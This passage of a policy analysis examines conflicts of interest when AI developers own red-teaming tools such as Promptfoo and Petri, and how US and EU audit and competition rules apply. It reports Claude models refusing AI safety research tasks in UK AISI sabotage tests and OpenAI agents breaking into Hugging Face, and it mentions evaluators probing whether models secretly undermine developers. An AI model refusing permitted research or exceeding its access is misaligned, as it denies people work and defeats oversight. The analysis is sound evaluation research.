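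The rule guards against inspectors who are too lenient with their own work, but it doesn't prevent them from treating competitors unfairly. An OpenAI engineer who has never worked on Claude could still design a default test that Claude is likely to fail. To prevent this, OpenAI would need a further rule that nobody in its model business decides how Promptfoo tests other companies' models.

Accreditation bodies visit inspection bodies and can withdraw their accreditation. IOSCO likewise expects an independent auditor to review whether a benchmark administrator follows its own rules. OpenAI would have to bring in a similar auditor, since outsiders can't see who opens a file on its servers. With access to the server logs, the auditor could check that quite cheaply.

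The larger drawback is that barriers can also block the conversations with model researchers that help Promptfoo's staff write better attacks. OpenAI could keep most of this benefit by letting the researchers explain weaknesses to Promptfoo's staff, while Promptfoo withholds customer records and competitors' test results from OpenAI.

Information barriers usually don't cover a company's top executives. An executive who sets the budgets for both Promptfoo and GPT can move six engineers from the Gemini integration to Frontier without seeing any confidential data. The barriers therefore limit what OpenAI learns much more than they limit its control over which work gets done.

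### Votes for outsiders

OpenAI could limit that executive's power by giving people outside the company votes on Promptfoo's roadmap. This would be close to IOSCO's fifth principle, under which an administrator whose ownership creates a conflict should set up an independent oversight function whose members represent a range of interests and counterbalance that conflict.

Suppose Promptfoo had a committee of nine, with two members from OpenAI, three from other developers, two from companies that use the tool and two independent researchers. It would vote on the default attacks, the severity ratings, the default grader and the order in which integrations get built. OpenAI couldn't win a vote without persuading at least three others. Anthropic and Google have the opposite interest, and they couldn't win by themselves either.

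The committee's votes would have to bind OpenAI. Otherwise, the committee would be an advisory board whose members could only resign in protest, as AMD did from BAPCo. It would also need engineers, because it might vote unanimously for better Gemini support and then wait a year if OpenAI had assigned nobody to the work. Reserving a fixed share of staff time for the committee's requests, such as a third, would solve this, though at a noticeable expense to OpenAI.

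MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Its members include companies that compete with one another, and no single member owns the tests. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own hardware and submit the results. In one division, everyone has to use an equivalent model, so that a company can't win by running an easier one. Before publication, entrants can inspect and challenge one another's results. As competitors, they have the expertise to spot a trick and a strong motive to report it.

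MLCommons has also applied shared control to safety testing. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chatbots with about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret, so developers can practise on the rest without seeing the actual test. Several models grade the answers together, so the result depends less on one company's idea of a safe answer.

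Shared control works less well for a red-teaming tool like Promptfoo than for a benchmark. A committee has time to argue over each version of a benchmark that changes every year or so, but a red-teaming tool may need a new attack within days. Committee members from other developers would also see attacks before release, so the early knowledge OpenAI has now would spread to a few large companies and still not reach small ones. And if every developer on the committee did badly on an attack, all of them would have a reason to call it unrealistic, even though they compete. Users and independent researchers should therefore hold enough seats to put an attack in the defaults over the developers' objections. On the committee of nine, that would take five seats, and they hold four.

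### How Petri works

A developer gives up the most control by transferring the tool to someone else. Anthropic did this with Petri, which it released in October 2025 and handed to Meridian Labs on 7 May 2026. Petri tests for bad tendencies in the model itself, such as deception or flattery, whereas Promptfoo mainly tests for security flaws in applications.

A Petri test begins with a seed, a short description of a situation. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses the example of a person at the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it. A model called the auditor plays this person and tries to get the target, the model being tested, to support destructive plans. In that role, the auditor might start by saying it has been awake for two days and wants to empty its savings tonight and drive to Nevada. The auditor also writes the target's instructions and makes up the results of any tools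 the target uses.

If the target urges caution, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a softer version of the request, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. The auditor still has a record of the failed attempt, but the target doesn't. This shows whether the target stays cautious when the request is reworded. By default, the auditor has up to 30 turns.

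A third model, the judge, then reads the whole record, including the abandoned branches. It scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. In the Nevada example, a target that refused at first but helped with the softer request might get a 6 for flattery. The judge also scores the test on qualities such as realism, so users can discard conversations that the auditor spoiled.

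Whoever controls Petri makes much the same decisions as Promptfoo's owner about which situations to test and what counts as bad behaviour. When it launched Petri, Anthropic acknowledged that reasonable people would disagree about the broadest dimension, "misaligned behavior", and encouraged researchers to write their own definitions.

### Petri before the handover

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. While Anthropic also controlled the tool, it had the ordinary conflict of interest of a company that tests its own product. The UK AI Security Institute's use of Petri was less ordinary. The Institute tried a pre-release version on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the Institute later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

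The Institute's report *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) cites Petri and covers Claude models. In its sabotage tests, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research tasks, especially when the stated purpose of the research concerned safety. Opus 4.1 refused much less often. This result matters to anyone deciding whether to use Claude for AI safety work, and the Institute published it in April 2026, when Anthropic still controlled Petri.

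The Institute didn't depend entirely on Anthropic, because Petri's code was public and ran on Inspect, the Institute's own framework. But when a government body tests Anthropic's models with Anthropic's tool, people will naturally ask who chose the scenarios. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the transfer, saying it wanted Petri to be independent of any AI developer so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral.

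### How independent Petri is now

In *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, Mitchell (2026) describes the transfer as Anthropic "giving up direct control". That seems right, because later versions of the software come from Meridian's own code repository and Anthropic no longer decides what goes into them.

Indirect influence is harder to judge. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the main pages of Petri's documentation names Meridian's funders or board members, or gives the terms of the handover. The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, says Anthropic continues to "support and use" Petri, but it gives no source and doesn't explain what the support is. Money, staff and free use of Claude would each create a different degree of dependence. An assessor applying the type A rules in ISO/IEC 17020 would have to settle these points before calling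 Meridian independent. Meridian could help by publishing its accounts and its agreement with Anthropic.

It is also only partly clear who writes the code. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration between Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team, based on work by Anthropic's alignment researchers. PyPI (2026), the main public library of Python software, has a record for a version released on 23 April 2026, two weeks before the handover. For the package's author, it gives the email address of Kai Fronsdal, lead author of the original Petri paper. Work on version 3 had therefore begun before Anthropic announced the transfer. The record doesn't show who employed Fronsdal or who has written the code since.

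Petri has no default models, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, so the user has to name an auditor, a target and a judge. This is better than Promptfoo's approach because nobody gets one company's grader without choosing it. But the documentation's examples use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, usually with an OpenAI model as the target. Anyone who copies them will usually have two Anthropic models test and grade a competitor's. An optional add-on called Dish tests models inside the coding agents that customers use. It supports agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but, according to PyPI, runs Anthropic's Claude Code by default.

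These examples are probably left over from Petri's time at Anthropic, and Meridian could rotate the companies in them with almost no effort. The built-in scenarios Petri inherited matter more. Anthropic released Petri with 111 seeds and 36 scoring dimensions, and it now has more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions. Much of its definition of bad behaviour therefore probably still comes from Anthropic, which may have trained its own models to avoid the same behaviours.

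Some evidence suggests that the maintainers support other companies' models. Meridian Labs lists a fix for Petri's descriptions of its simulated tools, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok had rejected. Without the fix, users would have had trouble giving those models a role that required creating tools. The fix came in version 3.0.5, released some time after 23 April, so it may have come before the handover.

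### Who pays for an independent steward

Anthropic compared the Petri handover to its donation of the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation. In December 2025, the protocol became part of a new fund there, the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The donation gave competitors a say over the budget through the fund's board, which also decides which projects to accept. The protocol's maintainers kept control of its technical direction.

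The protocol was easy to share because it is mainly a specification, and every company that uses it benefits when the others follow the same one. OpenAI had adopted it months before the donation. Competitors have no such common interest in a red-teaming tool, because each would like the tests to suit its own models. Promptfoo would also need much more upkeep, including new attacks and servers to run them.

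Governments can also fund these tools, and the best example is the UK AI Security Institute's support for Inspect. But public funding can change with little warning, as it did for Inspect Evals, a library of more than 90 ready-made tests that run on Inspect. METR, the UK Institute and its American counterpart all use the library. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that maintained it under contract, asked the Institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Arcadia received £53,000 for three months, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff.

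The maintainers estimated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and code contributions within a few days, and they expected to have fewer than 45. They asked private donors for $50,000 and got it, though one donor thought a larger funder should take over. The library has since moved to another nonprofit. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* accepts code only from people approved in advance and asks everyone else to report problems. This may be a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it means an outsider can't contribute a missing test to the main library without that approval.

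Neutral funding doesn't guarantee neutral staff either. One of Arcadia's engineers worked on the library for four to eight hours a week while contracting with Anthropic. AI developers employ many of the few people who have the necessary skills. Arcadia named the engineer's other client in its public appeal, which is probably the most a small nonprofit can do.

A steward can also close, leaving the developers in charge. The AI Safety Fund gives research grants with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute (no relation to Meridian Labs), ran it at first. After the Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over direct management of the fund. Nobody had to plan this, because the developers were the ones left with the money and staff to continue.

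### What a transfer of Promptfoo would need

The promises that OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders made in March 2026 left the decisions about the tool with OpenAI. To transfer the tool to a steward, OpenAI would have to hand over more than the code, which anyone can already copy. The steward would need the Promptfoo name, the account that publishes new versions, so that users' automatic updates came from the steward, and the unpublished software behind the 115 attack types that depend on Promptfoo's servers. If OpenAI kept that software, the steward would control the smaller part of the attack library and depend on OpenAI for the rest.

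Arcadia's figures give a rough idea of the cost. It budgeted £90,000 for three full-time posts over three months, or about £120,000 per post a year. At that rate, Promptfoo's 23 staff would cost about £2.8 million a year, and probably much more at Californian salaries. Servers and models would add to that. OpenAI could easily pay for five years in advance, so the steward wouldn't have to ask for more each year.

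OpenAI has good reasons to refuse a full transfer. It bought the company because it wanted the technology in Frontier, and it would be giving competitors much of what it had paid for. It could instead keep Frontier's version and the managed service, and transfer only the free tool with its attacks. The engineers would then have to choose an employer, and if most of them stayed at OpenAI, the free tool would be neutral but would fall out of date.

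Even after a complete transfer, if the steward left a GPT model as the default grader, OpenAI would receive answers from competitors' models whenever someone used that default. OpenAI's terms for API customers would limit what it could do with those answers. The steward could avoid this by setting no default, as Petri does, or by choosing a model with published weights and running it on its own servers.

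The measures work better together, because those that deal best with one problem often do nothing about another. Barriers can protect test data while the Gemini integration falls out of date, and a steward can treat every model equally but still run out of money. If OpenAI wanted to keep Promptfoo, the most useful combination would be audited barriers around test data, a committee that controls some engineers' time, and the disclosures that take almost no effort.

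| Measure | Coverage of models and attacks | Grading | What the owner learns | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals gaps but leaves them open | Helps users who can change the grader | Helps users who can avoid hosted features | Untouched |
| Specific public promises | Deadlines help, but thin integrations can meet them | Notice of changes helps; an existing slant stays | Untouched, unless the promises cover data | Helps for as long as the owner keeps them |
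| Internal barriers | Mostly untouched | Reduces pressure on staff | Strongest remedy if an auditor checks the logs | Untouched |
| Outside votes | Strong remedy, except for attacks that all developers dislike | Strong remedy | Untouched, and other developers may see new attacks early | Helps only if the votes control staff time |
| Independent steward | Ends the owner's control, but old scenarios and defaults may remain | Ends the owner's control, but its model may still grade | Solved only if the servers move and the owner's models don't grade | May get worse without long-term funding |

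## What laws and regulators require

Illinois, California and the EU now have rules about who may audit or evaluate an AI developer. None of these rules requires an auditor to disclose that its tools belong to the audited company or to a competitor. Nor does the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Rule | Who follows it | Whom the auditor must be independent of | What it asks about tools |
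|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers, from 2028 | The audited developer | A description of the audit's method |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law, from 2029 | Mainly the audited company | The standards and procedures the auditor applies |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for a state designation | The assessed company and its affiliates | A list of the "technologies" the auditor will use |
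| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The developer | Nothing about who owns them |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | Experts whom the European Commission appoints | Every model developer | Nothing explicit, though shared "resources" count against independence |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Not defined | Nothing |

### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor every year.

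The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but buying software probably doesn't. If OpenAI's auditor paid for the enterprise version of Promptfoo, OpenAI would earn money from its auditor, but people don't usually say that a supplier has a financial interest in each of its customers. The free version involves no payment. If an auditor used Promptfoo on Anthropic's models, the rule wouldn't apply to OpenAI, because OpenAI would be neither the auditor nor the audited developer.

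The auditor's report must describe the audit's method and any conflicts of interest among the staff involved. A careful auditor might name Promptfoo when describing the method, but wouldn't have to add that OpenAI owns it.

The audit also checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, for example whether it assessed catastrophic risks as it promised in its published safety framework. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents and might never run a test. The choice of tool would then matter earlier, when the developer runs its own tests.

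Legislators argued mostly about who could be an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes the Senate's Republican leader complaining that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being one. Amendments then clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors must turn down a job if a financial, business or employment tie, or any other interest, could reasonably be thought to compromise their independence or objectivity.

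This wording is broader than the Illinois rule because it isn't limited to relationships with the audited company. A paid Promptfoo contract is a business relationship with a company OpenAI owns, so a regulator could decide that an auditor who relies heavily on OpenAI's software isn't objective about Anthropic. That reading is untested, and it would be harder to apply to an auditor who had only downloaded the free tool.

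AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. A security firm that designed OpenAI's internal tests couldn't later audit them, but the ban doesn't cover an auditor who uses tests the audited company wrote. A provision more useful for this problem requires the report to describe the audit's limitations, including important gaps in the evidence. An auditor who knew that a tool had cut off Claude's answers would probably have to mention it, whoever owned the tool.

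SB 813 comes closest to covering the tools themselves. It creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and the Government Operations Agency must set the application requirements by January 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. An organisation that planned to use Promptfoo would presumably have to name it. The agency could also ask who owns each tool without needing a new law.

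The agency must also consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or on that company's affiliates. An organisation that couldn't assess OpenAI without Promptfoo's servers would struggle to meet this test. It could use the same servers to assess Anthropic, because OpenAI wouldn't be the company being assessed.

Laws on auditors mostly guard against an auditor being too lenient with a client. A tool owned by a competitor creates the opposite risk, that the audited company will look worse than it is. Rules about an auditor's dependence on its client don't address that risk.

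Hiring a designated organisation is also voluntary for developers under SB 813. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art tools, and to include adversarial testing. The requirement covers the quality of the tools but not who owns them.

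Developers can meet some of these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's rules on outside testing. Developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need technical expertise and must follow security rules, and the developer must give them adequate access.

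The EU's strictest definition of independence applies to the experts the European Commission appoints to evaluate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer. The Commission must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. This is the only one of these rules that expressly covers ties to competitors. If an expert with a paid Promptfoo contract applied to evaluate Claude, the Commission would have good reason to consider the contract, although it could still appoint the expert.

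The EU also has a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who advise on enforcement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for or contracting with any developer if this could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising. An expert could declare that they rely on OpenAI's software, but most people wouldn't think of the software they use as an interest.

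The 2026 regulation also allows the Commission to make a developer turn off its logging so that it can't watch the evaluation. If the Commission's experts tested Claude with Promptfoo's hosted grading, OpenAI's servers would receive Claude's answers, and Anthropic might not know. The experts' duty to protect business secrets should prevent this, provided they know where the tool sends its data.

### The White House accord and the evaluators' contracts

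President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". According to Reuters, it doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews. OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA control testing tools that an evaluator could use for this work.

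The details therefore depend on each developer's contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what they should) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
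| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to tool ownership because it covers the tests themselves. A similar review of Promptfoo's attacks and grading criteria could find bias that ordinary users would miss, but ITPro doesn't list Promptfoo in any of the four assignments.

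Depending on the assignment, evaluators can also use OpenAI's source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems. This access should help them find problems that outsiders can't see. But some of their evidence will come from systems OpenAI designed, and they could miss behaviour that the monitoring systems don't record.

In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. If Faculty carried out an audit covered by AB 1405, it would have to consider whether Accenture's deal impaired its objectivity.

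### Who decides what evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

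Anthropic and OpenAI both gave milder accounts. Anthropic said that returning evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek the right to approve whole reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

The sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Even this narrower power matters, because readers may need information that the developer considers secret in order to judge a risk. For example, an evaluator who found that a grader favoured OpenAI's models would want to publish the grading instructions and some of the misjudged answers, but OpenAI could object that both were confidential.

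A developer's influence on outside evaluators can be subtle. METR and Redwood Research wrote a report on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from it, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

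The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to compare two developers' models under the same conditions. Such comparisons would then depend more on publicly available tools, several of which belong to developers.

### An independent evaluator with a developer's tool

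A nonprofit with no ties to any developer would satisfy the Illinois ban on financial interests if it tested Claude with Promptfoo's default settings. Its staff would gain nothing from a good or bad result.

The nonprofit's independence protects the decisions it makes itself, such as which risks to examine and what to publish. The decisions it leaves to the tool, such as the choice of attacks and the grading criteria, are still subject to OpenAI's conflict of interest. An evaluator can remove most of that conflict by writing its own attacks and having people check the grades. METR largely avoids the problem by building on Inspect, whose developer sells no models.

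A sensible disclosure rule would cover only software that selects the tests, generates them or grades the answers. For each such tool, the auditor could name the owner and give the share of grades that a person checked. Requiring auditors to disclose the owner of every piece of software would be excessive. For example, if an auditor wrote a report about Google in Microsoft Word, readers would learn nothing from a disclosure about Word.

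Evaluators could disclose conflicts of interest without waiting for a law. Several already follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about them. METR has disclosed that free use of AI companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Free use of a developer's testing tool is a similar benefit, and an evaluator could disclose it in the same place.

### Merger review

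Audit laws apply after a developer already owns a tool. Merger law could, in principle, stop the purchase or attach conditions to it.

In the United States, companies generally have to notify the authorities of a deal worth more than $133.9 million, the threshold for 2026. Promptfoo's last known valuation was $86 million, but OpenAI may have paid more or less for the company, so the valuation doesn't show whether the deal crossed the threshold.

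Crossing it might not have triggered the duty either, because for deals of up to $535.5 million the duty also depends on the size of the companies. A software company is generally large enough only if it has at least $26.8 million in assets or $267.8 million in yearly sales. Promptfoo had raised $23.4 million in total, so it may have been too small at almost any plausible price.

The timing also suggests that the companies didn't have to wait for approval. Companies that must notify the authorities of a deal usually have to wait 30 days before closing it, but a week after the announcement, Promptfoo told users that it had joined OpenAI. Alternatively, the companies may have notified the authorities before the announcement, or the authorities may have ended the waiting period early. Notifications are confidential, so the lack of news about one doesn't prove that the companies didn't file.

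No competition authority has publicly announced a review of the purchase. Authorities can still investigate it, because the US ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition has no minimum size and applies to completed deals. They would need evidence that the purchase threatened competition, and continued support for Claude and Gemini makes such evidence harder to find.

European authorities have reviewed a small purchase of this kind before. NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai fell below the EU's normal thresholds for merger review, but Italy used a national power to refer it to the European Commission. The Commission approved the deal in December 2024, partly because customers had other software to choose from. OpenAI could make the same argument about Promptfoo, which has several free alternatives.

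### What a self-preferencing case would have to prove

In competition law, "self-preferencing" means a company favouring its own products, not a grader preferring its own answers. The leading European case concerns Google, which displayed its own shopping service prominently in search results and pushed competing services down. The Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024. The court also ruled that a dominant company breaks the law by favouring its own products only if the conduct departs from normal competition and is capable of harming competition.

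A similar case about Promptfoo would have to establish several things:

- OpenAI is dominant in a relevant market, such as red-teaming tools. Promptfoo is popular, but users can switch to other tools, and popularity alone doesn't prove dominance.
- Promptfoo treats competitors' models worse. The different output limits for Claude and GPT would be a start, but OpenAI could point out that Anthropic's interface requires a limit.
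- The difference could harm competition between models. This is the hardest part, because it isn't known how often companies choose a model based on Promptfoo's results.

American law is at least as demanding. A monopolisation case requires monopoly power and conduct that excludes competitors, and US courts seldom force a company to help its rivals. The FTC had an easier case against Intel, which it accused of abusing a dominant position in processors, than it would have against OpenAI, which faces strong competitors in models.

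A deception case, like the FTC's complaint over Intel's compiler, would not require proof that OpenAI dominated any market. If OpenAI advertised a comparison and hid that Promptfoo had tested the models under different conditions, the FTC could challenge the claim as misleading.

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of these problems of proof by setting fixed rules for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Act almost certainly doesn't apply to Promptfoo. It covers ten types of service, including search engines, operating systems and cloud computing, but not testing software. A service also normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify, while Promptfoo reported 130,000 worldwide. The Act's ban on self-preferencing concerns how prominently a platform displays products, so a low score in a red-team report wouldn't violate it.

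Frontier is a less certain case, because a platform that runs companies' agents might count as cloud computing. If the Commission designated it, the rule against gatekeepers using business customers' non-public data to compete with them would matter more than the one on self-preferencing. That rule could protect a developer that tested its own models on Frontier. It might not cover a bank's tests of Claude there, because the bank doesn't compete with OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't be the customer.

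The Act also requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital companies, whatever their size. Google's parent company and Microsoft are gatekeepers, so either would have had to report a purchase of Promptfoo.

In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google could give those cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get. The report didn't cover testing tools, but hosted grading raises a similar concern about what a tool's owner can learn. In September 2026, the agency confirmed a wider investigation of AI developers, but it has not published any findings from it.
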